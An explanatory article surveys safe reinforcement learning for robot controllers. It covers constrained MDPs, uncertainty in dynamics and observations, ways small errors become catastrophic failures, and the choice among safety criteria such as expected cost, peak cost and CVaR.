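# Safe reinforcement learning under transition and observation uncertainty

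## The decision problem and its two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network. Engineers use the method for walking robots, and researchers are trying it on cars, drones and power grids, where a high average reward does not make up for occasional crashes. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define its goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and in use.

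A robot that has to move fast near a drop is a convenient example because one bad step can end the run. In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained one such robot, a humanoid that runs at up to 2.5 metres per second and crosses gaps half a metre wide, guided by a depth camera on its head.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in a state s, which for the robot includes the positions and speeds of its body and joints and the shape of the ground around it. The policy π, the rule that the neural network implements, picks an action a, here a set of target positions for the joints. The world then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r, for example for forward progress. "Markov" means that the next state depends only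 on the current state and action.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards over one episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Standard training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π). The value function V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards, so it is higher when a robot is standing a metre from the edge than when it is sliding towards it. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

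The discount also sets how far ahead outcomes count. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a discount of 0.95 therefore gives a horizon of about two seconds. The humanoid's policy acts 50 times a second, so the same horizon requires γ = 0.99. A fall five seconds away then counts only about 8% as much as a fall now.

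In deep reinforcement learning, the policy network starts with arbitrary parameters, so the simulated robot stumbles about at first. To improve the policy, the algorithm repeatedly records the states, actions and rewards of many episodes, checks whether the return after each action was better or worse than the value function predicted, and adjusts the network's parameters to make the better-than-expected actions more probable. This is the policy gradient method, and in its actor-critic form a second network, the critic, learns the value function alongside the policy. Zhu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version that discourages large changes in any one update. They trained the policy in simulation and transferred it directly to the hardware, so it had improved only against the simulator's physics and simulated camera.

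### A budget for cost, and a price

A large negative reward can discourage falling, but somebody has to choose its size. A constrained MDP asks for a budget instead. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 when the robot goes over the edge and 0 otherwise, and C(π) stands for the expected discounted sum of costs in an episode. The problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

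where d is the budget. The usual solution introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which works as a price per unit of cost. An ordinary algorithm then trains the policy on the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step, and between policy updates the price changes by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

with η a small step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

For example, ignoring discounting, suppose the robot can take a fast route along the edge or a slow route well away from it. The fast route earns a return of 100 in 99 episodes out of 100 and ends in a fall, with a return of 0, in the other one. The slow route always earns 90. Expected return favours the fast route, 99 against 90, but its fall rate is ten times a budget of one fall per thousand episodes. With a penalty of λ per fall, the fast route's expected return becomes 99 − 0.01λ, so the best policy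 always takes it when λ is below 900 and never takes it when λ is above 900. The optimal policy under the budget takes the fast route one time in ten, for an expected return of 90.9 and exactly one fall per thousand episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy of a constrained MDP may have to randomise in this way. If taking more risk raises the return, the best policy will therefore use the whole budget on expected cost.

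The sudden switch at λ = 900 also suggests why the multiplier is hard to settle. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to multipliers that oscillate and overshoot. The plain update rule responds to the accumulated total of past violations, so it reacts late. They added the other two terms of a PID controller, one for the size of the present violation and one for how fast the cost is changing.

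That helps on only some tasks. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compares the two rules on eight simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the plain rule finished with an average cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62, while the rule with extra terms finished with a cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34. On another navigation task with the same limit, both rules stayed within it, and the extra terms gave the lower cost. The comparison used one setting of the extra terms for all tasks, and tuning might change the ranking. Neither rule guarantees that the final policy stays within the limit, so anyone who trains with a multiplier has to measure the cost afterwards.

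### Where uncertainty enters

Everything so far assumes that the transition probabilities in training are the real ones and that the policy sees the true state. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use the usual terms for failures of these assumptions, transition uncertainty and observation uncertainty. Transition uncertainty covers unknown parameters of the MDP and gaps between the training and test environments. Observation uncertainty is the gap between what the agent observes and the true state. They call the two structurally different because each acts at a different point in the control loop. Changed dynamics alter the next state but not the policy's choice in a given state. For example, a robot pushes off as it did in training, but its foot slides. A false observation alters the action, so the robot may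 take a step suited to different ground even when the physics are exactly as in training.

Zhu and colleagues encountered the first kind of uncertainty when their robot stepped on edges. Short steps save energy, so a policy trained this way tends to place its feet on the nearest edge, and the simulator's simplified contact physics allowed those footholds to work. Without a penalty for edge contact, the policy crossed a deep gap in 99.94% of simulated trials and in 3 of 10 real ones. With the penalty, it succeeded in all the simulated trials and in 8 of 10 real ones. Ten trials are few, and the real robot also used a real camera, so different dynamics may not explain the whole drop. The foot placements are consistent with different dynamics being a cause, since in simulation the average share of the foot resting on solid ground near the gap was 21% without the penalty and 84% with it.

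*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) gives an example of the second kind of uncertainty. A legged robot on a high platform misstepped and could not recover after its learned terrain mapper wrongly predicted solid floor under its feet. *CAP* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, describes sensor noise, blocked views, motion artefacts and complete loss of signal as routine.

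Either kind can have several sources, and they behave differently enough to keep apart.

| Source | In the dynamics | In the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Grip varies a little from one landing to the next | Distance readings jitter from frame to frame |
| Fixed mismatch | The real floor is always more slippery than the simulated one | The camera sits two degrees off its assumed angle |
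| An adversary's choice | A push comes at the moment of take-off | A small error makes the edge look farther away just before a step |
| Missing information | No sensor measures the load on the robot's back | The robot's own body hides the edge |

The MDP's transition probabilities can already represent random noise, and a policy can learn to leave a margin for it if the simulator has about the right amount. A fixed mismatch never averages out, because it causes an error in the same direction at every step. The adversary is usually hypothetical and is used to find the worst case. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes the common version for sensors, in which the adversary may shift each component of the observed state by up to a fixed amount ε at every step, while the true state stays the same. The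 counterpart for dynamics is the robust MDP, which assumes the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Missing information differs from these cases because every reading the robot does get may be correct.

### Chance, lack of knowledge and hidden states

Uncertainty also differs in whether learning could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, remains even with complete knowledge of the robot and the ground. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when this particular edge has a definite grip that the training data never revealed. A wider margin is the sensible response to chance. Lack of knowledge can also be a reason to collect data, or to keep away from the edge until the data has been collected.

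Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data can fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the textbook definition, when the data keeps coming from the same place. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit determines the label in a second region. Examples from the first region give no information about the bit, however many there are, but a single example from the second reveals it. Similarly, a robot that has logged a million steps in the middle of a platform has learned little about the platform's edge.

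The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to tell apart from a model's output. A model can predict a range of next states instead of a single one, and the range may be wide because the place is noisy or because it is unfamiliar. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that simple measures of this spread mix chance with lack of knowledge when the noise differs from state to state. With such a measure, loose gravel that the robot has crossed a thousand times could look as unfamiliar as a ledge it has never touched.

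In practice, engineers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by ensemble disagreement. They train several models on the same data from different random starting points, then compare their predictions of the same next state. The models tend to agree where training data is plentiful and differ where it is sparse. Disagreement is only a proxy, since Young proved that the models can agree while real uncertainty persists. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that, in one family of learned world models, disagreement ranked prediction errors well near the training data (a correlation of 0.678) but gave no clear ranking away from it (0.027).

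*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on automated driving, points out that models which predict only the next observation may agree with one another even when a hidden vehicle poses a danger. The formal model for such cases is the partially observable MDP (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP, but the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The observation may be noisy or incomplete and may fit several states. A good policy therefore has to use the history of observations and actions, or a belief, which is a probability for each possible state that the agent updates after each observation. Only small POMDPs can be solved exactly. In practice, as Murphy's overview explains, designers give the network its last few observations or a form of memory.

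Zhu and colleagues treat their task as a POMDP and give the policy a short history of distance images. When they removed this history in simulation, success on terrain with small boxes fell from 99.09% to 1.66%, presumably because the forward-facing camera has lost sight of a small box by the time a foot reaches it. Success on the eight other terrains stayed above 99.8%, so a test on those alone would have suggested that the policy did not need the history.

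The two kinds of uncertainty overlap in this model. If the floor's friction stays the same for a whole run and no sensor measures it, it is both an unknown parameter of the dynamics and a hidden part of the state. Murphy's overview calls problems with such hidden, fixed parameters "epistemic POMDPs". A policy with memory might infer the friction from its first few steps, if those steps are not already at the edge.

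### What counts as a catastrophic failure

A catastrophic failure is an outcome, such as a crash or a fall, that good performance elsewhere cannot make up for. Experiments record these failures differently, mostly because the available signals differ.

Ying and colleagues use the return to measure what they call "significantly negative outcomes". Their method limits conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases, and they tested it on standard locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Return is available in any task with a reward, but it is the least direct measure of harm. A robot that stays still earns a low return without harming anyone, while one that runs for a minute before falling off an edge may earn a high return.

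Safety-Gymnasium supplies a separate cost, so Spoor and colleagues could count a policy as unsafe when its average cost exceeded a limit. This criterion suits harm that builds up, such as wear or time spent above a speed limit. Their cost limits for the speed tasks were 25 and 400, which would be unreasonably high if each unit of cost were a fall. An average also doesn't show how the cost is spread across episodes, since a hundred episodes with a cost of 1 each have the same average as 99 episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 100.

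A fall is naturally recorded as a failure state. In their hardware trials, Zhu and colleagues counted any fall before the end of the course as a failure, and in training they ended the episode when the torso touched something or the body tilted too far. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the formal version, an absorbing state that carries a heavy penalty and that the process never leaves. An absorbing state can express a rule that must hold at every step, which a budget on expected cost cannot. However, it treats all failures alike, and someone has to decide how far a robot may tilt before it counts as a fall.

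The three measures can rank the same policies differently. In the two-route example, the fast route has the higher average return, but the slow route has no falls. A method that raises the return in its worst episodes may do so by making the robot fall less often, or only by letting it collect more reward before it falls.

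## Finding out how small errors become catastrophic failures

When a trained controller sometimes crashes, its developer first has to find the cause, because different causes need different remedies. A heavier penalty for falling barely helps a robot that falls only in places it has never visited, and a robot that keeps forgetting what it learned about a danger gains little from more data of the usual kind. Experiments have documented four mechanisms: averages that hide rare disasters, errors that build up over many steps, states unlike those in training, and the forgetting of dangers that have become rare. They can occur together, but each shows up differently in training and test records.

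### Averages that hide rare disasters

A policy can keep its average cost within budget and still have occasional disasters, because an average ignores how costs are spread across episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured this effect on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25 per episode, and compared its mean cost over all episodes with its mean cost over the ten worst. All the policies in this table kept their mean cost within the budget.

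| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| OQ-SAC, PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Ant | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| OQ-SAC, HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are navigation tasks among hazards, and the last two are running tasks with a speed limit. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and SAC-Lagrangian are standard algorithms that limit expected cost. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own method, penalises the predicted tail.

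Since costs cannot be negative, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall mean, and it reaches that limit only if all other episodes have zero cost. Both PointPush1 policies came close to the limit, so about one episode in ten accounted for nearly all their cost. Their near-zero returns were not a sign of caution, since both policies still exceeded the budget several times over in their worst episodes. In OQ-SAC's highest-cost navigation episodes, violations accumulated over a large part of the episode, so a single collision does not explain them.

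To recognise this mechanism, a developer has to record the cost of every test episode, because a training log that shows only a running mean omits the costs of individual episodes. The mechanism shows up as a worst tenth of episodes whose average cost is many times the overall mean. Not seeing this pattern is weaker evidence that the mechanism is absent, because a failure that occurs once in a thousand episodes has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 test episodes.

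### Errors that build up over steps

A controller makes many decisions, so a small chance of failure at each one becomes a large chance over a whole run. If a robot has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step, its chance of staying up for 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so it falls in about 63% of runs. At 50 decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds. To keep the chance of a fall in that time to 1%, the chance per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

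This calculation treats every step as equally risky, whatever happened before. In a real control loop, an error also changes the state from which the next action starts. Suppose a robot should walk along a line, and let x be its distance from the line. Each step multiplies the existing distance by a factor a and adds a new error of one millimetre:

x ← a·x + 1 mm

Each step adds the same error, whatever the value of a. If a is 0.9, the controller corrects a tenth of the robot's distance from the line at each step, and the robot never strays more than a centimetre. If a is 1, the controller corrects nothing, and the errors add up to ten centimetres after 100 steps. If a is 1.05, the existing distance grows by 5% at each step, and after 100 steps the robot is about 2.6 metres off the line.

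The third case can occur even in stable systems when a controller learns from recorded data alone, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They studied systems in which disturbances die away exponentially, both with no control and with an expert in control. They constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result holds for behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions by ordinary supervised learning, and for offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recorded experience.

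The proof uses two possible worlds that the learner cannot tell apart from the data. Each world has its own dynamics and its own expert, and each expert would destabilise the other's world. Taking no action would be stable in both worlds but would imitate either expert poorly. A learner that imitates well therefore has to act, and in one of the two worlds its policy amplifies small errors instead of damping them. In a simulation of such a system, taking random actions or no action gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both approaches ended up better than every learned policy.

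Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this exponential growth in error. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time, four or eight in their simulations, and carries them all out before observing the state again. Another is to collect demonstrations that cover a wide enough area around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both. Chunking carries a safety risk, since a robot partway through eight fixed actions cannot respond when its foot slides. If the system is unstable without control, as a standing humanoid is, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

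The theorem does not apply to reinforcement learning in a simulator, because the agent practises in the states that its own errors lead to. But it practises only in the simulator's version of those states. If an action that shrinks an error by a tenth in the simulator makes it grow by a twentieth on the real floor, the agent will not have experienced that growth in training.

A developer can look for this kind of growth by starting the robot and its simulator in the same state, sending both the same actions, and plotting the gap between their states over time on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a rising straight line. When errors compound, failures are also rare early in a run and become frequent later, whereas with a constant risk per step, a run that has lasted 15 seconds is no more likely to fail in the next second than it was at the start. In imitation learning,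 the typical sign of compounding errors is a policy that predicts the expert's actions accurately on held-out demonstrations but drifts away from the expert's behavior when it has control.

### How much one error can cost

Whether an error matters also depends on where it leads. A slip in the middle of a platform costs a moment, and the same slip at the edge ends the run. Ying and colleagues express this difference through the value function range (VFR), which is the value of the best state minus the value of the worst:

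VFR = max V(s) − min V(s)

They proved that the loss from changed dynamics and the loss from false observations both scale with this range.

The first case is changed dynamics, where the transition probabilities are P(s′ | s, a) in training and P̂(s′ | s, a) in use. Total variation measures the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a foot slides on 2% of landings in simulation and on 3% in reality, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.01. ε_P is the largest total variation between P and P̂ over all states and actions. The derivation has three steps.

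1. Let the robot take one step under the changed dynamics, and use the original value function V to value the state where it lands. The change in expected value is γ times the sum, over all next states s′, of (P̂ − P) · V(s′).
2. The differences P̂ − P add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Subtracting a constant from V therefore leaves the sum unchanged. If the constant is the midpoint between the best and worst values, no remaining value is larger than half the range. The absolute differences add up to at most 2ε_P, so a single step can cost at most γ · ε_P · VFR.
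3. The same loss can occur at every step. With discounting, the steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The result bounds the difference between J(π), the expected return in training, and Ĵ(π), the expected return of the same policy in use:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ε_P · VFR

The theorem as Ying and colleagues state it has an extra factor of 2 on the right-hand side, although their proof ends without it.

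For false observations, let ν(s) be the state that the sensors report when the true state is s. The policy then draws its action from π(· | ν(s)) instead of π(· | s), and ε_π is the largest total variation between these two distributions over all states. With r_max for the largest absolute reward in one step and J_ν(π) for the return under false observations, the bound is:

|J(π) − J_ν(π)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ε_π · VFR + 2/(1 − γ) · ε_π · r_max

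The first term has the same form as before, because a wrong action leads to different next states. The second term covers the immediate reward, which also depends on the action. Thus the two disturbances do damage through the same quantity, even though they enter the control loop at different points.

With a discount of 0.99 and a 1% total variation in the dynamics, the theorem as stated allows a loss of 1.98 times the range, which is the difference in value between the best state and the worst. The version in the proof allows a loss of 0.99 times the range, so even the tighter bound guarantees very little. With the same discount, if the policy's choices change by 1% and rewards are at most 1, the second bound allows a loss of 2 plus 0.99 times the range.

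The range still explains why errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step on a platform and nothing after a fall, with a discount of 0.99, and never falls in simulation. Its value is 100 on the platform and 0 after a fall, a range of 100. If the real edge adds a 1% chance of falling at each step, the expected return drops from 100 to about 50, because the discount acts like a 1% chance per step that the episode ends, and the new risk roughly doubles that chance. If the robot instead only stumbles, earning nothing for one step before it is upright again, its value is 100 when upright and 99 when down. The range is then 1, and by the bound in the proof the same 1% error lowers the expected return by at most 0.99, about a fiftieth of the loss from a permanent fall.

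The loss of about 50 in the first case is also the worst possible for rewards between 0 and 1. Lobel and Parr (2024) proved this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, using the same two-state example. The classical bound for such rewards gives 99 because it in effect misplaces another 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Their bound accounts for how much probability is left to misplace.

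Total variation is a more serious weakness, because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. A physics simulator such as MuJoCo computes a single next state for each state and action. If the robot's mass changes by 1%, the next state changes only slightly, but the total variation is 1, the maximum, because the two outcomes are different and each is certain. The first bound then allows a loss of 99 times the range, or 198 times as stated. When Ying and colleagues tested their policies by changing the robot's mass, larger changes reduced performance more. They took this as consistent with their theorem, but the bound cannot account for the trend, because total variation is already at its maximum for the smallest change in mass. The second bound has the same problem when a policy is deterministic. For a policy with normally distributed actions, a total variation of 1% corresponds to moving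 the mean by only a fortieth of the standard deviation.

A small range between the values of the best and worst states is not a sign of a good policy either. Two of the baselines in those experiments, a basic policy gradient method and an earlier method based on CVaR, lost little performance when the mass changed or noise corrupted the observations. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the methods' small range, which came from low values in every state. On the four-legged Ant task, the two methods earned average returns of 12.8 and 7.4, while PPO earned 3,372. A robot that can barely walk already earns so little that a heavier body can't reduce its return much. When the worst state is a fall with a fixed value of zero, the range can shrink only if the value of the best state drops. This is one reason their algorithm, CPPO, constrains the CVaR of the return instead.

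For a developer, the local range is more useful than the global one. The sum in the first step of the derivation includes only the next states whose probability changes, so an error is dangerous where neighbouring states differ sharply in value. A developer can find such places by looking through recorded episodes that ended well for steep drops in the critic's value estimate from one step to the next. At those points, a slightly different floor or camera angle could have made the episode end badly. The critic's estimate is least reliable in states the robot has rarely visited.

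### States unlike those in training

Both bounds use the largest error over all states, so accuracy in the states the agent visited during training is not enough to make them small. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration with agents trained on a limited number of small grid maps, each with one goal and one lava cell, and tested on new maps with the same rules. Agents that performed perfectly on the training maps still walked into the lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps. Many of the failures were of this kind rather than harmless timeouts.

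Averaging the action values of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes significantly. In one case, stepping into the lava had the highest value in a single network but not in the average of the nine. A separate classifier that blocked dangerous actions also helped, but with more than 100 training maps it reduced the share of maps the agent solved, possibly because it blocked safe moves.

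The same approach helped much less in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Five PPO agents that voted on each action, or averaged their preferences, fell into lava about as often as a single agent did. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference. On the grid, the fatal action comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and can't avoid it once in the air.

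Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, at least after training on only ten levels. It helped less ten steps ahead, and less after training on more levels. The predictions were meant to be used to call a human for help, but a warning one step before the lava may come too late, because the agent may already be in mid-air.

These older experiments used toy games and small networks. Current robot policies are often vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy performed well on five manipulation tasks, then failed in every trial when two objects swapped starting positions. A version refined by reinforcement learning also scored 0%.

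High success rates in familiar conditions do not predict which model will perform well when conditions change. Among six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest average success rate in unmodified scenes, but its rate fell to 73.91% when the scenes changed, and to 40.22% when the camera was moved. OpenPI had the smallest overall loss, 11.21 percentage points, and succeeded in at least 70.63% of trials under every type of change. Across all six models, changing the camera position or the robot reduced success rates the most, while changing the lighting had little effect. Unlike a change in lighting, moving the camera alters the relation between what the image shows and where the arm has to go.

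Conditions can also change in the middle of a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 policies this way, and moving the target object did the most harm to 11 of them. In a control experiment, it tested three policies on 1,000 camera cases, with the camera left in place, moved before the start or moved during the task. All three policies did better when the camera moved partway through than when they started in the changed view. Yet in 84 of the 3,000 combinations of policy and case, the policy succeeded in both fixed views and failed only when the view changed midway. Testing the old and new views separately would have missed these failures.

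The newer benchmarks measure task completion, so a robot arm that merely misses an object counts as a failure. Their results show how easily a policy ends up in unfamiliar situations, but not how often it then does harm, which Kenton and colleagues did measure. A developer should therefore count harmful and harmless failures separately when testing on held-out conditions.

The basic sign of this mechanism is that a policy performs much worse in conditions kept out of training than in training conditions. Changing one thing at a time, such as the camera, the layout or the floor, then shows what the policy depends on. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that even shifts which seem indistinguishable may push a policy out of the region where its training data supports reliable behaviour, so looking at the scene is not enough.

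### Forgetting dangers that have become rare

An agent can also fail in a situation that it once handled correctly. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an example from the video game Pong. The researchers counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle entered a zone at the bottom of the screen. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human blocked every move into the zone, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. One version of the agent then continued training without the blocking, but still received a penalty for entering the zone that was larger than any reward it could get in a game. It learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes settled at a low level above zero.

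To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues kept an agent under a blocker and counted the catastrophic moves it attempted per episode. They varied whether the network continued to learn and whether the agent sampled its actions at random or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Network still learning | Network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

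Random sampling could not be the main cause of the catastrophic failures, because removing it while the network was learning made them more frequent. The failure rate fell only when learning stopped. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten.

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network loses an earlier skill while training on something else. The policy uses the same network parameters in all situations, so every update for ordinary play also changes its behaviour near the danger zone. Once the agent learns to avoid the zone, it stops generating examples of it, and nothing corrects the drift until the agent enters the zone again.

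A related problem appears when the task changes. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, one task after another, and then repeated the sequence. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the cost was the angle at which it tilted. The rule about the mug never changed, but CPO's violations jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task was repeated. Unfamiliar states could explain the first jump, since the arm had never approached the button before. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the agent had already learned to push the button without spilling the coffee.

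The usual remedy in this field is elastic weight consolidation. After each task, the algorithm stores the value θ_i* of each network parameter θ_i and estimates a weight F_i for how much that parameter mattered. In later tasks it adds a penalty proportional to F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)², which discourages changes to the important parameters. Coursey and colleagues combined this with a reward from which they subtracted five times the cost. On the arm, the combination avoided the jumps in violations and reduced the average total cost from about 69,000 under CPO to about 25,000. However, its average success rate was only 14%, against 85% for CPO, so the mug may have been safer largely because the arm usually failed at its task. Costs also varied so much over the five training runs that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

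A second variant left the reward unchanged and gave more protection to parameters that had mattered in low-cost situations. It barely reduced violations. On a running robot that repeatedly lost and regained a leg, its total cost was about 6,300, compared with 7,400 for plain PPO and 390 for the version with the cost in the reward. Protecting old parameters only preserves the policy's existing behavior, and this policy hadn't learned to obey the speed limit because its reward didn't penalize speeding.

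In a training log, forgetting appears as violations that fall to almost zero and then return in bursts, often after a long quiet period or a change of task. Freezing the network and measuring violations again, as Saunders and colleagues did, helps distinguish forgetting from random exploration. A developer can also store a fixed set of dangerous states and check throughout training how much probability the policy gives to the fatal action in each. This check detects forgetting before the agent has to relearn the danger by causing another catastrophe. Deploying a frozen network prevents further forgetting, but the developer must choose a version saved when that probability was low. The robot then cannot adapt when its floor, load or body changes.

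## Choosing a safety criterion: average cost, worst tail or worst case

Before training, a developer has to specify in a formula which outcomes the controller must avoid and how often it may fail to do so. Suppose policy A returns 100 in 95 of 100 episodes and crashes in the other five, returning −900, while policy B always returns 40. Policy A has the higher mean return, 50, so ordinary training favours it despite the crashes. Some safety criteria would rule out policy A and others would allow it, depending on what the developer specified.

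### What each criterion permits

| Criterion | The limit | What it still permits | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average total cost at most d | Rare disasters, if most episodes cost little | Harm that adds up, such as wear |
| Probability of failure | Chance of a failure at most δ | Failures of any severity, up to that rate | Failures that are all about equally bad |
| Peak cost | Highest cost at any step at most b | Any number of smaller violations | Quantities with a hard limit, such as force |
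| CVaR | Average return of the worst fraction α at least β | Disasters much rarer than α | Outcomes that vary in severity |
| Worst case | Every outcome in a given set acceptable | Anything outside the set | Disturbances with known bounds |

Expected cost can hide danger within an episode as well as across episodes. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) gives the example of a car, which has to keep its distance at every moment because a collision can happen in a single step.

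If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of failure, and the developer can use standard methods for constrained MDPs. The two are no longer equal when costs are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after 500 steps adds less than 0.01 to the cost, so a policy could crash that late in every episode and still meet a cost limit of 0.01.

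For a system that runs indefinitely, even a tiny constant risk makes failure almost certain in the end. Lin and colleagues therefore compare policies by how fast the chance of survival shrinks. Over n steps this chance is roughly proportional to Λⁿ, where Λ is 0.999 if the risk is 0.001 at every step. When the risk varies, let d(s) be the chance that the state after s is also safe. Then log Λ is the long-run limit of

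(1/n) · log E[exp(log d(s₀) + … + log d(sₙ₋₁))]

where the expectation covers a modified process that always moves to a safe state. The exponential turns the sum of logarithms into a product of survival chances, so one step with a survival chance of a half halves the whole product. In their method, an emergency controller maximises this rate against the least helpful choices of a regular controller, which minimises running costs. The theory assumes a finite set of states, and the tests used a grid world and one simulated car task with a fixed layout.

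Peak cost is the natural criterion when a single large violation does the damage, but the multiplier method can fail with it. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. At each step an agent either stops, for a final reward of 4 at no cost, or continues, for a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5. The discount is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. If the agent stops with probability p at each step, its expected peak cost is (1 − p)/2, so p must be at least 0.2, and the best permitted return is 25.7. But no weight on the peak cost leads to p = 0.2, because the best policy for any weight is either to continue forever, which breaks the limit, or to stop at once, for a return of 4.

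The gap arises because the agent randomises at every step. If it randomised only once per episode, and continued for ever in 80% of episodes, its expected peak cost would also be 0.4, but its return would be 64.8. In an ordinary constrained MDP, randomising at each step can do as well as any method of randomising once per episode.

The example also shows a weakness in limiting the *expected* peak. At p = 0.2, the agent exceeds 0.4 in 80% of episodes, and a true cap on the peak would force it to stop immediately. Developers who use this criterion should check whether their software averages the peak over episodes.

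Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the multiplier with a rule that lowers the peak cost while it exceeds its limit and otherwise raises the return. They tested it on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and must stay near the centre of its track. A policy trained with this rule under constant gravity kept the peak cost within its limit when gravity varied, while one trained the same way with a multiplier method did not.

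A worst-case limit requires a bounded set of disturbances. If pushes of up to 50 newtons may come at any step, a policy that withstands the worst sequence of them withstands all the others. Without a bound, the criterion may not distinguish between policies, because if every policy has some chance of a fall, however small, they all have the same worst case. Ying and colleagues use CVaR because, they say, focusing on the worst case can make a policy so pessimistic that its average performance suffers.

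### CVaR in numbers

CVaR for a fraction α is the average return over the worst α of episodes. For α = 5%, policy A has a CVaR of −900 and policy B has a CVaR of 40, so only B satisfies a constraint that CVaR be at least 0.

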